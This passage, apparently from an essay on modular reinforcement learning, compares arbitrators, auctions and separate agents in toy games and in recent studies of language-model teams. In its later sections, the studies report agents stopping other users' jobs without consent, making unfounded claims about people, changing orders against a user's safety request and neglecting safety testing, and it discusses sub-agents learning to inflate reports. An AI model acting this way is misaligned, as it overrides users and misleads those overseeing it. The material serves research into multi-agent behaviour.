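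Mahajan and Seymour propose soft Q-learning instead. It replaces the maximum in the Q-learning rule with a smoothed maximum, and penalizes the agent for departing from a default policy, such as acting at random. Separately learned values then combine exactly if the rewards are combined with the same smoothed maximum. With little smoothing, the combined reward is close to the larger of the two rewards. This suits an agent that needs only one of the two juices, but not one that needs both. In another simulation, they simply added the rewards, and soft Q-learning still did better than plain Q-learning.

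They also found a weakness in the Sarsa rule that Russell and Zimdars recommend. It guarantees the best overall policy only if the total reward is fixed. In one simulation, the priority kept switching between the two juices. Under Sarsa, each learner evaluates whatever the agent is currently doing, so the estimates for one juice deteriorated while the agent pursued the other, and the agent had to relearn them after each switch. The soft Q-learning estimates stayed stable.

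### One reward multiplied by ten

In these experiments, the same researchers wrote all the rewards and could choose matching units. A programmer who takes sub-agents from different sources can't assume their units match. Simpkins (2017), in *Integrating Reinforcement Learning into a Programming Language*, gives the example of a bunny with one sub-agent for finding food and another for avoiding a wolf. The wolf is immediately to the bunny's right, and the food is just beyond the wolf.

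| Move | Food value | Wolf value | Sum | Sum with food reward × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.80 | −0.40 | 0.40 | 7.60 |
| Left | 0.62 | 0.95 | 1.57 | 7.15 |

(Simpkins has 0.72 where the table has 0.62, an arithmetic error that doesn't affect the choice.) With the original rewards, the bunny goes left and survives. If the programmer multiplies the food reward by ten, the bunny walks into the wolf, even though each sub-agent alone would behave exactly as before. Under the original rewards, going right is better by 0.18 for the food sub-agent and worse by 1.35 for the wolf sub-agent, so multiplying the food reward by more than 7.5 reverses the decision.

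Other simple rules fail in the same way. *Action Selection For Composable Modular Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Gupta, Anand and colleagues, 2021) describes two that let one sub-agent decide alone. Top-Q picks the sub-agent whose best action has the highest value. It picks the wolf sub-agent at first (0.95 against 0.80), but the food sub-agent after the change (8.0 against 0.95). W-learning picks the sub-agent that would lose most if the agent ignored it. It also picks the wolf sub-agent at first (1.35 against 0.18) and the food sub-agent afterwards (1.8 against 1.35).

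Rescaling every sub-agent's values to the same range makes the choice of units irrelevant, but it also gives every sub-agent's largest possible loss the same weight. If another sub-agent's goal were to keep the bunny's fur clean, very dirty fur would count as much as being eaten.

### An arbitrator that learns whom to trust

Simpkins and Isbell (2019), in *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, solve the problem of units by making the arbitrator a learner too. Its actions are the sub-agents, and it has a reward of its own. Their method, Arbi-Q, repeats these steps:

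1. The arbitrator looks at the state and selects a sub-agent.
2. The agent takes that sub-agent's favourite action, apart from occasional random exploration.
3. The arbitrator updates its value for having selected this sub-agent in this state, using its own reward.
4. Every sub-agent updates its action values, using its own reward.

For the bunny, the arbitrator's reward is 0 for meeting the wolf, 1 for finding food and 0.5 for any other step. In the example above, handing control to the food sub-agent is worth 0.5, because the bunny survives one more step and then meets the wolf. Handing control to the wolf sub-agent is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.95. Multiplying the food reward by ten doesn't change either number, because the food sub-agent's favourite action stays the same.

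Simpkins and Isbell tested this on a five-by-five grid where new food appears whenever the bunny eats, and the bunny reappears elsewhere after the wolf catches it. They first gave the two sub-agents similar reward scales, then multiplied the wolf sub-agent's reward by ten. After the change, an agent that added up Sarsa values settled at a clearly lower score. The change did not affect Arbi-Q, which scored about the same as the adding agent had before it. Arbi-Q also worked equally well when the sub-agents used Q-learning, because the arbitrator never uses their inflated values.

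In this test, Arbi-Q's arbitrator received the score itself as its reward, while the adding agent learned only from its sub-agents' rewards. This doesn't weaken the finding about scales, but someone still has to decide how much a meal is worth compared with a narrow escape. In Arbi-Q, they set that trade-off in the arbitrator's reward instead of adjusting the units of every sub-agent's reward.

The method also loses some of the savings from dividing the task. Each sub-agent tracks only the bunny and one other thing, so it has 25² = 625 states, but the arbitrator may need all 25³ = 15,625. Its table would then be half the size of an undivided agent's, because it chooses between two sub-agents instead of four moves. Simpkins and Isbell warn that Arbi-Q may not be worth using if the arbitrator can't ignore part of the state and there are nearly as many sub-agents as actions.

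Another limitation is that Arbi-Q can only take an action that some sub-agent rates highest. Gupta and colleagues show why this matters in a version of the bunny's world where a predator follows the bunny almost everywhere. When the food sub-agent is in control, it ignores the predator. The predator sub-agent rates all safe moves equally, so under its control the bunny survives but doesn't eat. The best policy is to choose the safe move that leads towards food. Adding up the sub-agents' values can find this move, because a small preference for food is enough to break the tie between safe moves.

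Their own method, GRACIAS, combines the two ideas. Its arbitrator chooses a weight between 0 and 1 for each sub-agent in every state, and the agent takes the action with the highest weighted sum:

$$a^{*} = \arg\max_a \sum_i w_i(s)\, Q_i(s,a)$$

This is ordinary addition when all the weights are equal, and Arbi-Q when one sub-agent has a weight of 1 and the rest have 0. The arbitrator learns the weights from a reward for the agent as a whole.

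Gupta and colleagues tested GRACIAS on the bunny's world, a racetrack and the Atari game Qbert, with five runs per method. When the reward scales did not match, GRACIAS learned good policies in all three, while adding led to poor ones. The scales did not affect Arbi-Q, as intended, but it learned slowly and also ended with poorer policies. Gupta and colleagues point out that Arbi-Q was already orders of magnitude slower than adding in the 2019 results, which plotted the two methods on different horizontal scales. An undivided network eventually did about as well as GRACIAS but needed more training. In Qbert, adding failed even with matching scales, probably because the importance of each sub-agent changes during the game.

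The sub-agents in GRACIAS use local Q-learning, and Gupta and colleagues expect the learned weights to compensate for the overestimates. This is plausible, because suitable weights would fix the earlier example in which the agent never moved towards either of its two goals. If the arbitrator gives one sub-agent a weight of 1 and the other a weight of 0, staying scores 0.9 and going to the first sub-agent's goal scores 1, so the agent moves. With the first weight still at 1, any weight below 1/9 for the second sub-agent would also work.

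Designers also use learned arbitrators when the parts being combined aren't sub-agents with their own rewards. *Heterogeneous Knowledge for Augmented Modular Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies agents that combine learned skills with rules and logic, and compares selecting one part with weighting several. In *Insect-inspired modular architectures as inductive biases for reinforcement learning* (2026), Staples gives a simulated forager four local controllers, for stabilising, avoiding, approaching and exploring. A learned arbitrator averages their proposed movements, with weights that depend on the situation.

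A term in the training objective encouraged this arbiter to favour one controller at a time, and after training it gave nearly all the weight to one at each moment. Over six runs, the forager's average return was −2,799 (standard deviation 964), compared with −3,778 (standard deviation 628) for an undivided network with memory and a similar number of parameters. That gap is only about two standard errors, and the divided controller varied more between runs. Episodes last at most 256 steps, so a return of −2,799 means that the forager still spent many steps dangerously close to the predator. All four controllers learn from the same reward, so the experiment tests a division of labour but not conflicting objectives.

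### Arrow's theorem inside an agent

Learned arbitrators need an extra reward that someone has to write. It would be more convenient to have a fixed rule that combined the sub-agents' preferences fairly, whatever units they used. Bhat, Isbell and Mateas (2006), in *On the Difficulty of Modular Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Partial Programming*, argue that no ideal rule of this kind exists. They treat the sub-agents as voters and the actions as candidates, and apply a theorem about voting that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved. Simpkins and Isbell list the conditions that an ideal rule should meet:

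- **Universality:** the rule works for every possible set of sub-agents.
- **Unanimity:** if every sub-agent prefers the same action, the agent takes it.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the choice between two actions depends only on what the sub-agents think of those two.
- **Scale invariance:** rescaling one sub-agent's values doesn't change the choice.
- **Non-dictatorship:** no sub-agent gets its way all the time.

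If there are at least three actions, no rule meets all five. Majority voting, for example, does not depend on scales and has no dictator, but it fails universality. Suppose three sub-agents rank three actions in the orders A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so whichever action the agent picks, a majority prefers another. The three builders who kept changing partners were in the same kind of cycle.

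Adding up the values meets every condition except scale invariance. That is not a problem if the values are comparable, meaning that one point is worth the same to every sub-agent. Multiplying one sub-agent's reward by ten then makes its objective ten times as important, so the agent's choice should change. The values are comparable in Russell and Zimdars's design because its sub-agents' rewards are parts of a single total.

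Arbi-Q keeps scale invariance and gives up non-dictatorship. Simpkins and Isbell think of the arbitrator as an extra sub-agent that always gets its way, following Bhat and colleagues' proposal of a "benevolent dictator". This description is slightly loose, because the arbitrator can only choose among the sub-agents' favorite actions. In any single state, the dictator is the sub-agent that the arbitrator selects, which is tolerable because the arbitrator may select a different one at the next step. In GRACIAS, a change of scale can alter the choice at first, but the arbitrator can learn new weights that undo the effect.

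If the sub-agents' values are multiplied together, making one sub-agent's values ten times larger makes the product for every action ten times larger, so the ranking stays the same. But this method works only if all values are positive, so it fails universality and does not get around the theorem. In the bunny example, the wolf sub-agent's value for going right is negative, and scaling up the food values would only lower the product. Adding a constant could make every value positive, but the choice of constant can change which action is chosen. Separately written sub-agents will often differ in their zero points as well as in their units.

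The theorem assumes that the arbitrator knows only the sub-agents' preferences and can't compare their strength, so it doesn't show that agents with conflicting sub-agents must behave badly. The sub-agents can't learn to supply the missing information through more training, but a designer can supply it by choosing a common unit or writing a reward for the arbitrator.

### Selling the right to act

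A market can also give sub-agents a common unit. In *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning*, Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2020) build an agent whose parts bid for the right to act. Each part can do one thing, such as move the agent left, and learns how much to bid in each state. The highest bidder acts and pays the second-highest bid, so no arbitrator has to weigh preferences.

The winner receives any reward from the environment, and it also sells the new state to whichever part wins the next auction. If b is a bid, the profit of the winning part i is

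$$U_i = \underbrace{r(s_t, i) + \gamma \max_k b_k(s_{t+1})}_{\text{income}} \;-\; \underbrace{\max_{j \ne i} b_j(s_t)}_{\text{price}}$$

The sub-agents that lose neither receive nor pay anything. A sub-agent that does useful work early in a task can earn money for it, even if the environment gives a reward only at the end.

Suppose an agent on a line of six positions earns 0.8 for reaching the last one, and the discount factor is 0.9. One position before the goal, the sub-agent that moves right bids 0.8, because the move earns that reward. Two positions before the goal, the same move earns no reward, but the sub-agent can sell the new state for 0.8, so it bids the discounted value, 0.72. One position further back, it bids 0.648. The sales pass the reward backwards along the line, as the Bellman equation does.

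These bids are the action values of the best overall policy. Chang and colleagues prove that bidding true action values is a Nash equilibrium for the parts, and that the part with the best action then always bids highest. The idea that bids should match action values is older. In John Holland's bucket brigade, a learning method from 1985, parts bid for the right to act and paid the previous winner. But Chang and colleagues knew of no earlier proof that such bidding would optimise the agent's overall performance.

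The guarantee is weaker than in a single auction, where a sub-agent that knows for certain what winning is worth does best by bidding honestly, whatever the others bid. Here the worth of winning depends on what other sub-agents will bid at the next step, so honesty is the best choice only if they are honest too. The game can also have bad equilibria. Suppose winning is worth 1 to one sub-agent and 2 to another, and they bid 100 and 0. The first wins and pays nothing, while the second would have to pay 100 to win. Neither can gain by changing its bid alone, so the agent keeps taking the worse action.

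Inflated bids also mislead the parts that acted earlier. The previous winner receives the highest bid, but the current winner pays only the second-highest. A part could win with a bid of 5 for a state worth 0.8 to it and still pay little, while the previous winner would receive 5 for leading the agent there. Chang and colleagues call this a market bubble.

Their remedy is to give each part a clone that can do the same thing. In equilibrium, the two clones bid the same amount, so the highest and second-highest bids are equal and the winner pays the full value of winning. This also discourages overbidding. If a clone copies the bid of 100, the winner pays 100 for something worth 1. However, this only works if the clones learn similar bids. If one bid 100 and all the other parts, including its clone, bid 0, no part could gain by changing only its own bid.

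The first experiment had a single state and four actions worth 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Cloned sub-agents learned bids closer to these values than sub-agents without clones or sub-agents that paid their own bid instead of the second-highest. On the line of six positions, none of the versions without clones found the best policy. In some, sub-agents bid almost nothing. In a version where the seller received the highest bid and the buyer paid the second-highest, the sub-agent that moved left outbid the one that moved right. The best version had clones and passed exactly the second-highest bid from buyer to seller, so no money appeared or vanished between steps.

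Chang and colleagues then gave the parts longer skills. In a task with two rooms, three parts could open a red door, go to a green goal or go to a blue goal. At first only the green goal earned a reward, and later only the blue one did. The bidding agent learned the original task faster than a single network that chose among the same three skills, and it adapted much faster when the reward moved. The researchers suspect this is because each part learns from its own sales, so the parts can adjust in parallel. In another task, the parts rotated or shifted images of handwritten digits until a fixed classifier could recognise them. The agent's average reward was 0.933 out of a possible 1.

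The parts in these experiments are responsible for different actions, whereas the sub-agents in Q-decomposition are responsible for different objectives. All the money comes from one environmental reward, so the parts value reward on the same scale. If a cost sub-agent and a time sub-agent bid for control of Yusuf's journey, each would bid according to its own reward. Multiplying one reward by ten would multiply that sub-agent's bids by ten, so the outcome would again depend on the units chosen for each reward.

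Even with a shared currency, each sub-agent maximises its own profit, so the whole agent can get stuck in an equilibrium that is bad for it, as separate agents can. But the whole agent's designer can copy the sub-agents and rewrite the payment rules without their agreement, which a planner could not do with Xenia and Yusuf.

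## Separate agents and sub-agents compared on the same problem

To compare separate agents with sub-agents directly, we can give both arrangements the same small problem. Two researchers, Dana and Emil, share a computing cluster overnight, and each can draw on it modestly or heavily. A heavy draw earns a user 1 point, and a modest draw leaves 3 points for the other user. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, use the resulting payoffs, shown here with Dana's first:

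| | Emil draws modestly | Emil draws heavily |
|---|---|---|
| **Dana draws modestly** | (3, 3) | (0, 4) |
| **Dana draws heavily** | (4, 0) | (1, 1) |

If each user has a separate, selfish agent, both agents draw heavily, because doing so earns an agent one more point whatever the other does. The result is (1, 1).

Now suppose one agent controls both draws and has a sub-agent for each user. Its four plans give the users (3, 3), (4, 0), (0, 4) or (1, 1) points, for totals of 6, 4, 4 and 2. An arbitrator that maximises the sum therefore picks two modest draws, which give (3, 3). The selfish agents reach (1, 1), which is the only Pareto-dominated outcome, so no arbitrator with positive weights would choose it.

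The outcome still depends heavily on the arbitrator's weights. If it puts a weight of w on Dana's payoff and 1 − w on Emil's, (3, 3) is worth 3 and (4, 0) is worth 4w, so it picks (4, 0) when w is above 0.75. Emil's sub-agent reports that this plan is worth nothing to Emil, but it can't change the plan. If Emil had a separate agent, it would draw heavily too, which would raise Emil's payoff from 0 to 1 and cut Dana's from 4 to 1.

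Separate agents can also reach (3, 3) if each gives enough weight to the other user's payoff. If an agent puts a weight of v on the other user's payoff and 1 − v on its own user's, a heavy draw gains 1 − v and loses 3v. A modest draw is therefore better whenever v is above 1/4, and the agent is indifferent at exactly 1/4. The arbitrator's threshold comes from the same comparison between a gain of 1 for one user and a loss of 3 for the other. But the arbitrator needs only one suitable set of weights, whereas each separate agent needs its own. If Dana's agent puts 0.3 on Emil's payoff while Emil's agent stays selfish, the outcome is (0, 4).

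Willis and colleagues have users sign a contract to pay each other a share of their earnings, as in the reward exchange described earlier, rather than rely on goodwill. Even a one-sided contract can help. Suppose Dana alone promises Emil 40% of Dana's payoff. Dana's agent still draws heavily, but Emil's agent now gets 1.6 points for a modest draw and 1.4 for a heavy one, so it draws modestly and Dana keeps 2.4. Both users do better than at (1, 1), although the total is 4 rather than 6.

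With three users, the size of the payments needed also depends on who receives them. In one version of the game, the users form a circle and each user's restraint gives 3 points to a single neighbour. Restraint becomes worthwhile when each user gives up more than two fifths of its payoff if the payments are divided equally between the other two, but only more than a quarter if each user pays just the neighbour whose restraint benefits it. An arbitrator that weights the users equally picks restraint for all three without any payments.

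*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* reports a similar comparison with learners trained from scratch, in a version of the apple harvest. A single learner collected more apples than any group. Groups of two to four still did well, but groups of five to seven stripped the patches bare. Seven learners did much better when each kept only 29% of its own reward and gave the rest to the others. They collected about 540 apples in total, compared with about 208 when each kept 46%, but still fewer than the single learner. Under a fully shared reward, all seven would have earned more if one had followed the single learner's policy while the other six stood idle in a corner. Sharing rewards removed the motive to overharvest, but the seven still had to learn to coordinate.

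### Honest and strategic reports

So far the arbitrator has known what each plan is worth to each user. If it has to ask them, Dana can exaggerate. Suppose Dana reports k times the true values while Emil reports honestly. Two modest draws then appear to be worth 3k + 3, and a heavy draw for Dana alone appears to be worth 4k, so the arbitrator switches to (4, 0) once k is above 3.

If both users exaggerate, only the ratio of their factors matters. Suppose the system accepts factors of up to ten. Neither user can lose by choosing ten, so both do, and the arbitrator picks (3, 3) as if they had been honest. But because it always receives the maximum from both users, it also picks (3, 3) on a night when Dana's results matter four times as much as usual, even though (4, 0) is then worth 16 in total and (3, 3) only 15. Payments like those in the road contract would restore honesty. If Dana had to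 pay for the 3 points that Emil loses, she would gain 1 point by exaggerating and pay 3.

How a person can gain by misreporting their preferences depends on the rule that combines the reports. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) studies systems that train a model on the judgements of several people. In one of its examples, option a is worth 1/2 to each of two people, and option b is worth 3/4 to the first and 3/8 to the second. A system that maximises the lower of the two payoffs picks a. But if the first person claims that a is worth only 1/4 to them, the lowest payoff is 1/4 for a and 3/8 for b, so the system picks b and the first person gains by understating a payoff. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) also treats misreporting as a problem for such systems, and uses mechanism design to make honest reporting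 worthwhile.

The sub-agents in Q-decomposition have no such motive, because each report is a prediction, and learning changes it only to make it more accurate. Suppose Dana's sub-agent starts with a value of 13 for the plan that gives Dana 4, and all the other values are correct. The arbitrator tries this plan because 13 is more than 6. The sub-agent observes a reward of 4 and, with a learning rate of 0.1, lowers its value to 12.1. After 15 trials the value is below 6, and the arbitrator returns to two modest draws.

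Now suppose the designer trains the sub-agent's reports by trial and error to maximize reward. The report of 13 produced a reward of 4, and an honest report would have produced 3, so learning reinforces the inflated report. The earlier update rule would correct the exaggeration using the same experience. The bidding parts in the internal auction also learn by maximizing reward, which is why Chang and colleagues needed payment rules that make honest bids an equilibrium.

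A motive to misreport could also appear in less obvious ways. If a designer trains many versions of each sub-agent and keeps those with the highest rewards, the designer may be selecting versions that overstated their values, even though each learned only from prediction errors. A sub-agent built from a language model might exaggerate because it was instructed to look after one user. These are inferences from how the training works, not experimental findings.

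Honest sub-agents can still be wrong, for example when they use local Q-learning. They can also keep undervaluing a plan that the arbitrator never tries, because they get no chance to correct its value.

### What changes when the parties choose for themselves

The most visible difference is that a separate agent picks only a row or a column of the table, while an arbitrator picks a cell. But central control doesn't guarantee the best cell. An arbitrator that lets one sub-agent at a time make the whole decision, as Arbi-Q does, would get (4, 0) from Dana's sub-agent or (0, 4) from Emil's. It could alternate between them for an average of 2 each, but it would never reach (3, 3), because neither sub-agent gets its highest payoff there.

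With separate agents, Dana and Emil also each decide what counts as a good night, and nobody has to compare their payoffs. Changing the units of Dana's payoffs wouldn't affect two selfish agents, but it can change the choice of an arbitrator that adds up payoffs, as in the bunny example. Whoever sets the arbitrator's weights or units therefore decides how to trade off one user's interests against the other's, perhaps without realizing it.

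A separate party may also be able to leave. Suppose Emil can withdraw from the shared agent and draw heavily, which guarantees at least 1 point. Even an arbitrator that cares almost only about Dana must then offer Emil an average of 1. Its best option for Dana is (4, 0) on two nights out of three and (3, 3) on the third, which gives Dana an average of 3⅔. A sub-agent cannot withdraw, so the arbitrator can leave it with 0 every night.

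Trust in reports matters to a shared agent because it acts on them directly. Separate agents don't need reports if they can see how much the others draw. When they negotiate, though, each has to decide whether to believe the other's claims and promises, and a promise to draw modestly gives little assurance if the other agent can break it.

Other learners also affect separate agents and sub-agents differently. For Dana's separate agent, a modest draw is worth 2.4 points on average if Emil's agent draws modestly 80% of the time, but nothing once Emil's agent has learned always to draw heavily, so what Dana's agent learned earlier is then out of date. Dana's sub-agent learns a value for each of the four combined plans, and these values stay at 3, 4, 0 and 1 whatever Emil's sub-agent learns. In longer tasks this advantage is only partial, because a plan's value then depends on what the arbitrator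 will do later, which changes as the sub-agents learn.

Finally, the two arrangements need different definitions of success. For separate agents, a solution is a Nash equilibrium, such as (1, 1), or an agreement that they can enforce. For an arbitrator with known weights, it is the best plan under those weights. If the weights are unknown, it is a coverage set, which here contains (3, 3), (4, 0) and (0, 4). This set can include a plan that the person who gets 0 would reject.

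### Arrangements in between

Some systems combine features of both. In *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), each separate agent chooses every k steps whether to hand control to a mediator or act for itself until the next choice. The mediator learns alongside the agents, and its reward is the sum of the rewards of the agents that handed over control.

Such a mediator would solve the cluster problem without forcing anyone to take part. If Dana and Emil both commit, it picks a modest draw for each. If only Dana commits, it acts only in Dana's interest and draws heavily, so Emil can't exploit Dana's decision. A user whose partner commits gets 3 by committing and 1 by staying out. If the partner stays out and draws heavily, both choices give 1, so committing is never worse and sometimes better. The scheme depends on the mediator knowing who has committed before it acts.

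Other arrangements divide control and interests in their own ways:

| Arrangement | Who chooses the actions | Whose interests count |
|---|---|---|
| Mediator | The mediator for those who commit, the others for themselves | The total for those who commit, otherwise each agent's own |
| Contract to share rewards | Each agent | A mixture of one's own and the others' |
| Team trained together | Each agent, from its own observations | The team's owner |
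| Internal auction | The highest-bidding part | Each part's profit, paid out of one common reward |

A single agent could in principle replace a team that serves one owner, but the team's members may still fail to coordinate. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes nine language-model agents that each had to send a job to service A, which could complete six, or service B, which could complete two. They had identical instructions and couldn't see one another's choices. In one condition, all nine agents chose A in all 24 runs, so they completed six jobs in each run and left B idle. A single controller would have sent two jobs to B. Even without a controller, the agents would have completed about 7.4 jobs on average if each had chosen B with probability one quarter.

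### One agent for everyone or one for each user

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared the two arrangements in more realistic settings by giving deployed language models instructions and tools in simulated workplaces. The models didn't learn from rewards in these experiments, so the results show how existing models behave when several users delegate to them, not what reinforcement learning from scratch would produce.

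The study covers 77 scenarios in four settings and up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba. In each scenario, several users together want more of a shared resource than is available. Either a single coordinator serves all the users, or each user has a separate agent. The separate agents can exchange messages in one version but not in the other. Most scenarios ran 20 times in each version. The table gives results for two of Anthropic's models in three of the settings, with separate agents that could exchange messages.

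| Setting and measure | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget: share of the best possible job value | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software release: share of the best possible release value | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic: urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

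The computing-budget setting resembles Dana and Emil's problem. Between 4 and 16 researchers share a nightly allowance of model output. In one scenario, their jobs need 288 million tokens (short pieces of text), but the allowance is 100 million. The jobs start automatically, so an agent that does nothing still uses a lot of the allowance. Without messages, the separate agents reached only 7% of the best value with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5.

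Much of this failure looks more like passivity than greed. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of agents that took any action fell from 66% to 10% for Sonnet 5, and from 82% to 25% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol. Larger teams also spent more of the allowance on jobs that never finished. But the OpenAI and Alibaba models often acted against other users, stopping or shrinking their jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Opus 5 never did this. Runs with such interference usually had higher total scores, so a group score can reward behaviour that individual users would object to.

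The comparison also mixes the effects of divided interests and divided information. The coordinator's first message describes everyone's jobs, including which ones can wait until Friday, while separate agents have to find this out from one another. The clinic setting, in which between 17 and 52 agents try to place urgent patients in a full calendar, helps separate the two effects. GPT-5.6-sol's separate agents succeeded 36 percentage points less often than its coordinator when each patient's facts arrived over several calls, but 4 points less often when each patient gave all the facts in one call. For Opus 5, the gap shrank only from 14 points to 12.

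In 80% of the cases that Opus 5's agents missed when the facts were scattered, at least one agent had every relevant fact by the end. A common mistake was to book the urgent patient on a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. This was the opposite of the selfish behaviour in the two-user game, because the agents were too reluctant to take a place from someone who needed it less.

In the fourth setting, personal assistants arrange group meals and trips. Each scenario contains one specific request, such as a user's wish to eat early because of a medication schedule. The coordinator honoured it about twice as often as separate agents did. The request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but that agent had read it before ordering in only 47% to 67% of runs.

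Different remedies worked in different settings:

- For the computing budget, an extra agent that led the team raised the score at every team size. With an instruction to rank jobs strictly by value, such teams even beat the coordinator when there were four or eight users.
- For the software release, telling all the agents the release manager's order of priority mattered most. A leader without guidance made the hardest scenario worse, cutting Opus 5's score from 65% to 38%.
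- In the clinic, stricter booking instructions raised success from 71% to 95% for Opus 5 and from 65% to 92% for Sonnet 5.
- For the personal assistants, a leader didn't help. When Opus 5 simply repeated its failed runs, it honoured the request 46% of the time. When the system blocked orders until the agent had read its messages, this rose to 73%.

Teams with these remedies sometimes beat the coordinator, but the coordinator hadn't received the same help. In the computing-budget setting, for example, the leader was told to put the allowance where it did the most good and not to aim for equal shares, while the coordinator was only told to do its best for everyone. The better results may come partly from clearer goals. Paliskara and colleagues also used language models to judge whether users had consented to interference and whether agents had made false claims, and didn't check these judgements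 against human ones.

### Teams with the same goal

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) removed the competing users and gave all the agents in a team the same task, with two conflicting objectives. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, because treatment costs $4,000 and discharge costs $500. Even a program that treated 27 of the 28 sepsis patients among the 100 test patients, and nobody else, would cost an average of $1,445 per patient.

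The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, usually in about 30 runs for each design and model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models, 5 for a fourth and 1 for a fifth. On a second task, recommending popular news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, and the other models had gaps of between 12 and 17. A model's gap on one task was therefore a poor guide to its gap on the other. On a third task, writing consulting proposals, one older model had a clear gap and most of the others had smaller ones.

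A lower safety score in these tasks usually meant a better business score, so the team and the single agent could both be on the Pareto front and balance the two objectives differently. Srinivasan and colleagues treat the single agent's balance as the right one because it has all the information and has been trained to behave safely. That seems reasonable with lives at stake, but it is a judgement about which objective matters more.

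They trace much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. They had another model read the records of each run and note whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed harmful results and tried to fix them. Teams did these things less often. In the sepsis task, single agents scored an average of 24 points higher than teams across the five models. The difference was 4 points among runs that were alike in testing, noticing and fixing, so these behaviours account for 84% of the gap.

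The evidence is much weaker for the news task, where the same behaviours account for 16% of the gap and the result isn't statistically significant. Even the 84% doesn't prove causation, because the researchers controlled which runs used a team but not whether the agents tested or fixed anything. Some other feature of a run could have affected both its testing and its score.

It didn't reliably help to have the agents review one another's work, to give them a group chat, or to tell every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a document with safety requirements for the whole system and to make one programmer safety lead, with permission to change anyone's code. On average, this raised the sepsis score by 32 points, to slightly above the single agent's level. In the news task, it raised the score by 8.5 points, closing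 about two thirds of the gap, while a safety lead without the document added only 1.5 points.

Like an arbitrator, the safety lead is a single agent that can act on the result as a whole. The other agents keep their own tasks, but none of them can block a safety fix by treating it as someone else's job. All five models were from Anthropic, so other companies' models may respond differently.

### The case for having one's own agent

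Neither study gives users much reason to prefer separate agents, but their scores leave out some possible benefits, such as privacy. A coordinator has to see everyone's requests, while a patient's own agent could ask for an early appointment without revealing the diagnosis to an agent that also serves other patients. Paliskara and colleagues measured completed work, bookings and honoured requests, so keeping more information private would not have improved an arrangement's score.

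Separate agents also protect users against a biased coordinator. Suppose Emil thinks that a shared agent will choose (4, 0) with probability p and (3, 3) otherwise. He expects 3(1 − p) points from it and 1 point from separate selfish agents, so separate agents are better for him only if p is above 2/3. If two heavy draws gave each user 2 points instead of 1, the threshold would be 1/3. A user should therefore accept less bias from a shared agent when uncoordinated agents do less damage.

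Such bias can be unintentional. A shared agent may favour users who describe their needs vividly or whose work is easier to measure, or it may follow a designer's weights that the users have never seen. In the computing-budget setting, the leader was instructed to rank jobs strictly by value and told that giving a team nothing was a normal, defensible outcome. Ranking jobs this way is sensible for maximising total value, but a researcher whose jobs never ran might want an agent that argued for them.

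However, having a loyal agent wasn't enough to protect users in the experiments. In the personal-assistant setting, the user who made the special request had a separate agent to represent them, but the coordinator honoured the request more often than the separate agents did, including when it concerned the user's safety. In 65% to 77% of runs with separate agents, depending on the model, at least one agent changed the shared order in a way that went against the request. Agents also made unfounded claims about people in more than half of the runs with the two Anthropic models.

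A compromise is to let each user keep a separate agent but give only one leader the power to act. In one version of the computing-budget experiment, only the leader could start, stop or resize jobs, while the users' agents could watch and argue for their users. This arrangement gives each user an advocate and lets them choose what to disclose. But the advocates can't refuse the leader's decision, so a user who gets nothing is in much the same position as Emil's sub-agent.
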